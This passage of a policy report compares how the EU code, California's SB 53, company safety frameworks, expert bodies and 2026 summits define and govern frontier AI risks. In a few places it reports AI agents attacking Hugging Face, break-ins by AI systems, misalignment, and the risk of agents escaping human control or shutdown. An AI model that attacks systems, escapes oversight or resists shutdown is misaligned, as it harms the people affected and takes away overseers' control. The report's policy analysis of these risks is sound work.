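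The thresholds are not equivalent across companies. A model could meet Anthropic's CB-1 and be far below OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, since the two measure different abilities. Many thresholds also depend on words such as "meaningful", which testers could interpret differently. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more exact. A model meets it by helping the company make one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

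The EU's code lets companies choose their own tiers, within limits. For each specified risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must add a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail, and justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it sets its thresholds but doesn't specify the levels.

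### What the developer must then do

A company that signs the EU code may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. The company makes this judgement itself, but must send the AI Office a report explaining it before the model goes on sale. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the duties behind the code, which include testing models against attack and protecting them from theft.

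SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, but does not directly ban releasing a dangerous model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

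The law therefore makes a company's voluntary promise enforceable, at least in principle. The strength of the duty depends on what the company promised.

### What twelve companies have promised

The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, all from the French group SaferAI, first appeared in December 2025. It covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after pledging to do so at Seoul. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the pledge but had not published one.

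The researchers assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency. The overall score weights four areas equally: finding risks, analysing risks and setting limits, reducing risks, and governance.

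| Company | Overall score | Strongest area | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Reducing risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Finding risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Reducing risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Reducing risks (28%) | Finding risks (7%) |
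| Amazon | 18% | Reducing risks (23%) | Finding risks (11%) |
| xAI | 16% | Finding risks (22%) | Reducing risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Reducing risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Finding and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Reducing risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The median score is 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what other companies already do. The gap between 54% and 100% is harder to interpret, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

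Some of the specific findings are more useful than the totals. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. OpenAI described in detail how it would secure models at the High level, but not at the Critical level, which Astra has since reached. It did commit to halting development at the Critical level if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. This argument uses marginal risk to justify doing less, and if every company followed it, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

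Companies can also change their frameworks when they become inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber capability. The final version, published that August, had no such thresholds.

The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that writes well. They don't measure whether thresholds are set at sensible levels. Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, so its 34% describes an old version.

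### One model under three sets of rules

Alder, an invented company, trains a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It has annual revenue of $600 million, sells in the EU and California, and has made the Seoul pledges. Its framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. In tests, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary business software, which crosses Alder's own cyber threshold. Safeguards block most malicious requests, but a tester gets around them in a day. Under the framework, Alder "may consider" delaying release in this situation.

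| Step | EU, if Alder signs the code | California | Alder's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the model? | Yes: 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> | No: the total is below 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes, if the model matches the most advanced ones |
| What must Alder test for? | Four specified risks, plus any others it identifies as systemic | Nothing under SB 53 | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |
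| How much danger is too much? | Alder's own measurable tiers, with a safety margin | No limit under SB 53 | Alder's own threshold, which the model has passed |
| What must Alder do? | Hold back or restrict the model until the risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office | Nothing under SB 53 | Consider a delay |

The EU code requires Alder to test for manipulation and loss of control, two risks that its own framework omits. It also requires the company to take the jailbreak into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The same test results have no consequences under California's SB 53.

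Suppose Alder then spends another 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so SB 53 applies. Alder must publish its framework and comply with it, but the framework states only that the company may consider a delay. Alder can therefore decide against a delay and release the model, apparently without a violation. If Alder had promised in its framework not to release such a model, releasing it could cost the company up to $1 million, about 0.17% of its revenue.

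A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one. But publication gives companies a reason to be precise, because customers, journalists and groups such as SaferAI can see when a promise is vague. Stelling and colleagues also consider it unclear what a court would count as a violation. If Alder's revenue were $400 million, it would not need a framework, only a basic transparency report, incident reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk.

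### Harms that no test before release can measure

Alder's model may also lead thousands of customers to stop hiring graduates, which no test before release would show.

In California, the lost jobs would not count even after the extra training, since they involve no deaths, property damage or single incident. Under the EU code, Alder would have to consider economic security when it lists possible risks, but could drop the subject if it found that older models had the same effect. Alder's framework doesn't mention jobs, and larger companies' frameworks have similar filters. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in hiring is not easy to measure, and a government might be able to remedy it.

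These filters are reasonable for deciding whether to release a model next week, because engineers can't act on a risk that nobody can test. But they also lead companies to omit, or set no limits for, dangers that most lists of frontier AI risks include. Cohere left out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered the research immature. Google DeepMind set no limit for acceptable risk from models with unintended goals because its thresholds for them were still exploratory. Almost no company described a way to find kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet, although such surprises were the World Economic Forum's original reason for talking about frontier risks.

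The EU code partly remedies this by requiring signatories to keep monitoring a model's effects after release. For risks outside the four specified ones, it also lets them use other criteria where capability tiers aren't suitable. Alder could survey its customers every six months and report to the AI Office how many had closed entry-level posts. The survey wouldn't cover its competitors' customers, so a labour ministry would have to collect the same figures from every large developer to see whether hiring was falling across the economy.

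## How expert bodies sort and rank frontier AI risks

Five expert bodies published assessments or classifications of AI risk between February and November 2026. They use different headings and emphasise different dangers. They don't face the release deadlines that can lead a company to leave out risks nobody can test in time, so they can use records of past harm and specialists' opinions as well as tests.

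### Five ways of grouping the same dangers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts eight risks into three groups. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy, so the report uses "systemic" differently from the EU and from finance. Malicious use takes up about half the pages on risks, but that may only reflect how much research exists. China Daily quotes the lead writer, Stephen Clare, as saying that the original idea was to build a shared evidence base because there was little consensus on the technical facts.

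The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* appeared in July 2026. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years and a fuller report is planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The preliminary report represents the members' "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell how many accept a particular finding, such as the statement that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking.

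The panel arranges its findings by subject, so benefits and risks appear side by side. It covers AI's environmental impacts, which Bengio and colleagues left to other assessments, and pays close attention to children. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel recommends no policies, but at the launch Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

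A national cybersecurity standards committee issued China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the framework sorts risks into endogenous, application and derivative risks, which roughly means those from the technology itself, from its use, and from the knock-on effects of that use. The document also includes a separate framework for AI agents. Sorting by origin helps officials find whoever can fix a problem, since a developer can repair a flaw in a model but may have no say over how a hospital uses it. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Stanford researcher who cites the framework's three updates as an example of step-by-step rule-making that other countries could learn from.

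Britain's Alan Turing Institute chose five priority threats in September, with no separate category for fraud or job loss. According to Qazinform, two of the five are AI misalignment and loss of meaningful human control, which can occur separately. A misaligned system, which pursues something other than what people intended, may still be easy to switch off, and people can lose control of a system that works as intended by handing decisions over to it. The institute warns that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor, because nobody has shown that operators can safely shut down systems already in use. It is planning a major research programme on these threats, so the list also serves as a research agenda.

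The World Internet Conference's report followed in November. Its writing group came from the conference, two Chinese universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng heads. Model developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, also contributed or commented.

| Source | Sorted by | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, February | Source and impact | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
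| United Nations panel, July | Subject | AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; management, governance and reliability |
| China's framework, September | Where the risk arises | Endogenous; application; derivative |
| Alan Turing Institute, September | Threat | Cyberattacks; democratic instability; misalignment; loss of meaningful human control; chemical and biological misuse |
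| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November | Main impact | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential risks |

How a report groups risks can affect what readers learn from the same evidence. The UN panel and the World Internet Conference's writers, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both cite an experiment in which nearly 1,000 secondary school students practised mathematics with AI. Under the heading of social risks, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that students whose tool could give them the answers later scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used AI. The UN panel, writing about education, adds that a second tool, which gave hints instead of answers, improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm.

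### The World Internet Conference's five areas

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh provide the most explicit assessment of the five. For each area they rate the evidence and the severity in words.

| Area | What it covers | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already |
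| Information integrity | False or misleading content produced and spread on a large scale | Such content keeps spreading, and detection is unreliable | Substantial harm already, with growing reach |
| Critical systems | Errors, failures or attacks affecting AI in infrastructure, public services and important decisions | More high-risk uses and more overreliance | Increasing, and potentially significant |
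| Social cognition and structure | Slow effects on jobs, education and independent judgement | Still emerging | Limited now, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, spread of dangerous capabilities | Mainly capability tests and expert opinion | Harm beginning to appear; potentially severe |

They consider misuse, information integrity and critical systems the most pressing risk areas. For information integrity, they cite a deepfake video from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election that contained the false claim that candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

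The report's "misuse" category describes a cause, although the report claims to sort risks by impact. A criminal attack on a payment system therefore falls under two headings again. A biological attack could come under misuse, which includes access to dangerous knowledge, or under catastrophic risk, which includes the spread of dangerous capabilities. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that one incident often involves several areas, and they sort each incident by its primary impact.

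Economic harm has no heading of its own. Banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers comes under critical systems, and job losses come under social cognition and structure. This sensibly avoids treating a payment failure and a slow fall in hiring as the same kind of problem. But the five headings don't mention concentration of power, so a government that copied the list could easily overlook it.

The report excludes military uses. It would count an AI agent's false alarms in a hospital but not in a missile-warning system. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh attribute the exclusion to their research focus, so it isn't a judgment about how dangerous military uses are. But it leaves out some possible catastrophes in the area where their evidence is already thinnest.

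### What each kind of evidence favours

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use three kinds of evidence: safety tests of models and agents, records of incidents, and the judgement of experts and institutions. The top-ranked risks tend to differ depending on the kind of evidence used.

Suppose an official has to rank three dangers (the figures are invented). Last year there were 1,000 recorded cases of voice-cloning fraud, which cost €10,000 each, or €10 million in total. There were also 10 break-ins at hospitals, which cost €5 million each, or €50 million in total. An engineered pandemic would cost €1 trillion but has never happened.

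Fraud ranks first when experts count incidents. When they test what the newest model adds, the break-ins or the pandemic rank first, because criminals can already clone voices with older tools. If experts rank by expected cost, the pandemic's place depends on how likely they think it is. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives an expected cost of €100 million and puts it first, while a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 gives €1 million and puts it last.

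Capability tests capture cyber risk well because progress is easy to measure. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, a test in which agents reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. No comparable test measures how much trust a society has lost. The results are also ambiguous as evidence of risk. Helped by advanced models, the developers of the Firefox browser made 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This is evidence of a powerful ability to find flaws, but each fix also closes a route for attackers.

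The panel also warns that models may have memorised the test answers, and that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Most testing is in English, but models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use a local language and a mobile payment service that the testers never considered.

Expert judgement is the only one of the three that can cover unprecedented events. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use it to include artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important fields. They find no rigorous scientific guarantee that people could control such a system, and they urge caution in research that could lead to one, which is advice that counts of past incidents could not support or refute.

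As with the World Economic Forum's survey, the answer depends on whom the organisers ask. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI* describes a World Internet Conference seminar in July. An executive of Weibo, a social media company, spoke about the erosion of social trust and the disruption of public opinion. The chief scientist of 360 Group, a security company, reported 23 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an AI agent, and ten related products. Both speakers contributed to the November report. Their knowledge is valuable, but each understandably worried about the danger closest to their own work.

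Agreement among experts can also be weaker than it looks. According to Qazinform's summary, the Turing Institute's researchers find "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk". Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both accept that statement, but they would probably disagree about how much to spend on prevention.

### What a media count can prove

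The incident figures come mainly from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects media reports and sorts them automatically. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh count about 2,700 records in it for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average therefore rose from about 225 to 383 and then to at least 575.

A single confirmed case in these records, such as a deepfake fraud, can prove that a harm is no longer hypothetical. With enough cases, analysts can also see which methods criminals use and what kinds of victim they choose.

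A rise in the OECD's incident totals doesn't prove that harm is growing at the same rate. If 10,000 incidents happened every year and journalists reported 27% of them one year and 46% the next, the count would rise from 2,700 to 4,600 with no change in the number of incidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn in a footnote that media coverage and changes in how the OECD collects records affect the totals. Yet in their severity rating for misuse, they mention that incident numbers "continue to rise rapidly", which gives the trend more weight than their own warning justifies.

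A media count is also a poor way to compare kinds of harm. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, but a company that loses money to a cloned voice has good reason to keep quiet. When a graduate never gets an interview because a company has automated the job, there is no event for a journalist to report. The monitor's total includes hazards as well as incidents and covers AI in general, including disputes over automated decisions, so it can't show how many of the harms needed a frontier model.

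Compulsory reporting would produce better figures, at least for the companies it covers. The United Nations panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. The panel also wants a common standard for analysing AI use without revealing users' private data.

### Choosing a response without numerical limits

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh decide what to do about a risk by placing it on two axes, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it can spread and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

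| | Fairly local consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly, warn others and help victims | Test before deployment, and keep ways to take over, roll back or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for years and adjust early |

A wave of voice-cloning fraud would probably go in the top left box, and changes in employment in the bottom right. The boxes apply to situations, so risks from the same area can go in different boxes. A risk can also move as safeguards improve or more organisations use the technology.

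The axes have no numerical cut-offs, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the placements as qualitative comparisons. Some of the probabilities are so poorly known that exact cut-offs would mostly have given a false impression of precision. But the method doesn't specify how to weigh the parts of urgency against each other, and the result for loss of control depends on that weighting. Serious cases are rare, which suggests low urgency and monitoring, but the time to intervene could be very short, which suggests high urgency and tests before deployment. The report chooses the tests for advances that could lead toward superintelligence, but a ministry that gave more weight to frequency could apply the same method and choose monitoring.

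### How ready 24 countries are

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined whether 24 countries could act on such priorities, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers did not combine the indicators into a total score or rank the countries.

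| Dimension | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator (countries in the top two tiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems, audits and detection of anomalies (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
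| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Reducing risks and controlling deployment (5) |
| Accountability and the AI ecosystem | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments have found it easier to set up offices and write standards than to check what companies do. Sixteen of the 24 countries reach the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but only six do for incident reporting, which helps explain why analysts depend so heavily on the press.

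Some of the low figures partly reflect the scoring rules. To reach the top two tiers for controlling deployment, a country's authorities must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers but no occasion to use them can't score above B. A country with a comprehensive AI act in force also can't score above B on laws until a regulator has penalised, banned or investigated a specific product, or held a regulatory meeting about one. Requiring evidence of action is a good way to avoid rewarding laws that exist only on paper, but it also lowers the scores of countries that had no reason to act.

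A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so secretive governments may be better prepared than they appear. EU regulations count separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law can improve the ratings of three of the 24 countries.

High-income countries did better overall. According to Global Times, Zeng had already said this at the July seminar, about six weeks before the cut-off date for the data. The comparison with poorer countries is shaky because the lowest income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The study chose countries partly because public information about them was available, and it warns against extending the findings to others. The wider picture is probably worse. The United Nations panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

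Many of the 130 questions also concern AI in general, such as whether civil servants receive training in it. A country could do well on these and still be unable to test a leading model. The panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do so.

To improve incident reporting, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that countries agree on common fields for reports, share near misses and name specialists whom their counterparts abroad can contact. They also recommend joint exercises, and give the example of Polaris II, which the World Health Organization ran in April 2026. Several countries practised exchanging information and moving staff during a simulated outbreak.

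## Whether the category should be narrow or broad

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Two months later Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, argued for a wider view, telling Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the risks of AI "do not arise only at the frontier".

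A narrow list of frontier AI risks contains a few severe dangers, usually catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A broad list also includes harms such as concentration of power, lost jobs, discrimination and damage to public information. Many people take a position in between. Yoshua Bengio, for example, adds only concentration of power to the narrow list.

### The case for a narrow list

Supporters of a narrow list argue that rivals are more likely to agree on it. Suppose 100 governments consider a text, and each has a 90% chance of accepting any one item, whatever it thinks of the others. About 73 would accept a text with three items (0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.73), but only about 35 would accept one with ten (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35).

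In a real negotiation, an extra item can win signatures as well as lose them, a possibility the calculation leaves out. A country with no AI companies may care little about rules for testing models and sign only if the text also promises it computing power or training. This case is realistic because governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue.

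Campaigners have proposed deliberately narrow agreements. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed a compact on four extreme risks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that scientists and former politicians launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar demand of the countries that host AI development, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

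A red line forbids one specific thing, but that thing can come from any field, so drawing red lines isn't quite the same as keeping a short list of hazards. For example, the EU AI Act already bans some forms of social scoring, which can be done without a frontier model. A government could therefore support red lines and still want a broad list of hazards.

Another argument for a narrow list is that officials can test for the items on it. Amodei asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. By contrast, no test before release could show how much power a company will gain from a model. But if testability were the only criterion, loss of control might not belong on the list, because laboratories can test for only some of the abilities involved.

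A narrow list can also direct scarce expertise to the worst dangers. Gill, as quoted by Head Topics, cites a finding in the *World Development Report 2026* that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A ministry with one such team, or none, can't work on everything. But the same figures also support a broad category. Poorer countries lack people who can respond to a breach, whichever model caused it, and more money for testing institutes in rich countries would not supply them.

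### The case for a broad list

Supporters of a broad list suspect that a narrow one reflects the concerns of the countries and companies that build the models. Two speakers at a Security Council debate in September 2025 treated being left behind as one of the dangers of AI. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", and that Algeria's foreign minister said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary technology regulations.

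Developers have a commercial reason to leave their own market power off lists of frontier risks, but this doesn't make the risks they do include wrong. A new pathogen, for example, would reach Mogadishu as well as San Francisco, and Mogadishu has fewer hospitals.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council how measures against misuse can hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, its staff used a Chinese model to help repel them, because comparable American tools were more restricted (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A government that considers only misuse will tend to favour tighter restrictions, and may notice too late that victims needed the same tools as attackers. This is a good reason to consider who has access to a model, though it is only one company's experience of one attack.

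The broad view also gives more weight to people whom AI harms now. Gill is concerned about AI deployed anywhere without adequate safeguards, accountability or understanding of the local context. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, says in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A clinic that relied on a chatbot in one of these languages could give patients bad advice, even if the model was several years old.

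Defenders of a narrow category can answer that a health ministry can withdraw a clinic's chatbot by itself but can do nothing about an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad. International meetings are short, they can argue, and should deal with problems that countries can't handle alone. This argument is persuasive where the ministry is able to test the chatbot. In many countries the ministry can't, and there even a local harm is a reason for international help.

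The other complaint is that narrow lists miss slow harms. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises a session, apparently at the 2026 summit in New Delhi, in which one speaker argued for more attention to loss of autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion. The speaker said these harms compound and threaten democracy. Supporters of a narrow list can accept this, and they usually reply that slow harms need long monitoring, which an emergency meeting on escaped agents is poorly suited to organising.

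### Different lists for different forums

Both sides could have their way if the narrow and broad lists of risks went to different forums. The British government took this view at Bletchley, where it kept to misuse and loss of control and left other harms to other bodies, and it still seems to hold it. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband asked the Security Council for rigorous tests of frontier models, more visibility into companies and stronger defences. His list for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 was much longer, including jobs, the protection of children and financial stability.

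This arrangement is sensible in principle, but the forums aren't equally useful to every country. Finance ministers already meet through the G20 and can act on much of what they agree about banks. Most of the countries that complain of being left behind have no seat of their own in the G20. They have one at the UN's Global Dialogue, but that forum ends in a co-chairs' summary rather than a decision. When an official proposes to discuss a harm "elsewhere", it is reasonable to ask whether the affected countries will take part and whether any of the participants can act.

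### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

The summits moved towards the broad view, which is visible even in their names. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris in February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and New Delhi in 2026 was the AI Impact Summit.

The time that the Paris summit took from frontier risks went partly to neglected harms and partly to industrial policy, and most advocates of a broad risk list do not have industrial policy in mind. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source applications and sustainable energy use. Macron wanted €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a European investment plan of €200 billion.

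Sixty-one countries signed the Paris declaration, including China, India and Germany. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance warned against what he considered ideological interference and against regulation that could hold back AI, an objection that would have applied to any text that led towards more rules. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

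### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France called the September meeting during the UN's high-level week. The four invited speakers gave the Council different lists of risks. Bengio listed concentration of power alongside misuse and loss of control, while Amodei left out concentration of power. Sam Altman of OpenAI focused on keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control, and Delangue focused on unequal access.

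According to the United Nations record, Bengio named almost the same three risks in the September 2025 debate, before the summer's incidents, so his list was not a reaction to them. In that debate, he included disinformation under malicious use and warned of a "disproportionate economic, political or military concentration of power".

The speakers disagreed much less about what governments should do. Xinhua reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and that Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying them. Amodei proposed that countries notify one another of incidents significant to global security. Delangue went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share the full record of what an agent did. A country can support all of these proposals without deciding whether concentration of power is a frontier risk.

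The governments' disagreement was about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that fast progress was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. His remarks give no indication that the United States would accept a global regulator if the category covered two risks rather than five.

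China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and objected to countries forming exclusive technology groups. He wanted open-source development, cross-border cooperation and action by companies against misinformation and hate speech, a broader list than Amodei's. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first but argued that each state should decide on the controls itself. He also insisted that any dialogue be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia therefore accepts human control, a central item on the narrow list, but rejects international control. France, by contrast, asked for common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN.

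### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Two days before the Council met, Norway and Finland launched an appeal that avoids the dispute over lists altogether. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to "serious risks to safety and security" and mentions recent break-ins by AI systems, but it doesn't list the hazards it covers. Its demands concern procedure:

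- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to expertise.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

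Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is helpful, but nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas governments have yet to agree on which capabilities count or who would measure them. Choosing thresholds would also require governments to choose hazards, which would reopen the dispute that the drafters avoided.

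Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch on 21 September. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since two were Finnish and one was von der Leyen. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries and the Commission. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit in November, the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to Gill. The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so support extended beyond Europe. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch.

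### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron's text is the clearest example of a narrow list among the agreements of late 2026. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), summarising the Élysée's account, reports that signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with special attention to loss of control and to malicious use in cybersecurity and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

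The duties extend beyond the listed hazards. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and create ways to interrupt their systems. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. A liability rule could help the victims of a harm that nobody tested for, if the damage was large enough. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes, however, that the Élysée's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties.

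The French presidency called the declaration the first to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had already made safety pledges at Seoul in 2024, so the novelty is probably that companies and governments signed the same text.

Leaders of eight other countries took part in the meeting, in person or by video. Five of those countries signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* counts six signatories, including France. Macron claimed commitments "from everyone" in a post that evening, reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), although three of the participating countries, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, were not among the first to sign.

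All five countries that joined France had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call at its launch. France, the host of the narrower text, was therefore the only country that text initially added to the states that had already asked for control of frontier models.

Support grew quickly afterwards. Just before the Bridgetown summit, Gill counted 17 states and 10 AI developers, and on 23 November Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. These figures may not be directly comparable. One state can supply two leaders, as Finland did in September, so the rise from 17 to 18 doesn't prove that another country had joined.

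The reasons for staying out are less well documented than the signatures:

| Country | Part in the Paris meeting | Reason for not being among the first to sign |
|---|---|---|
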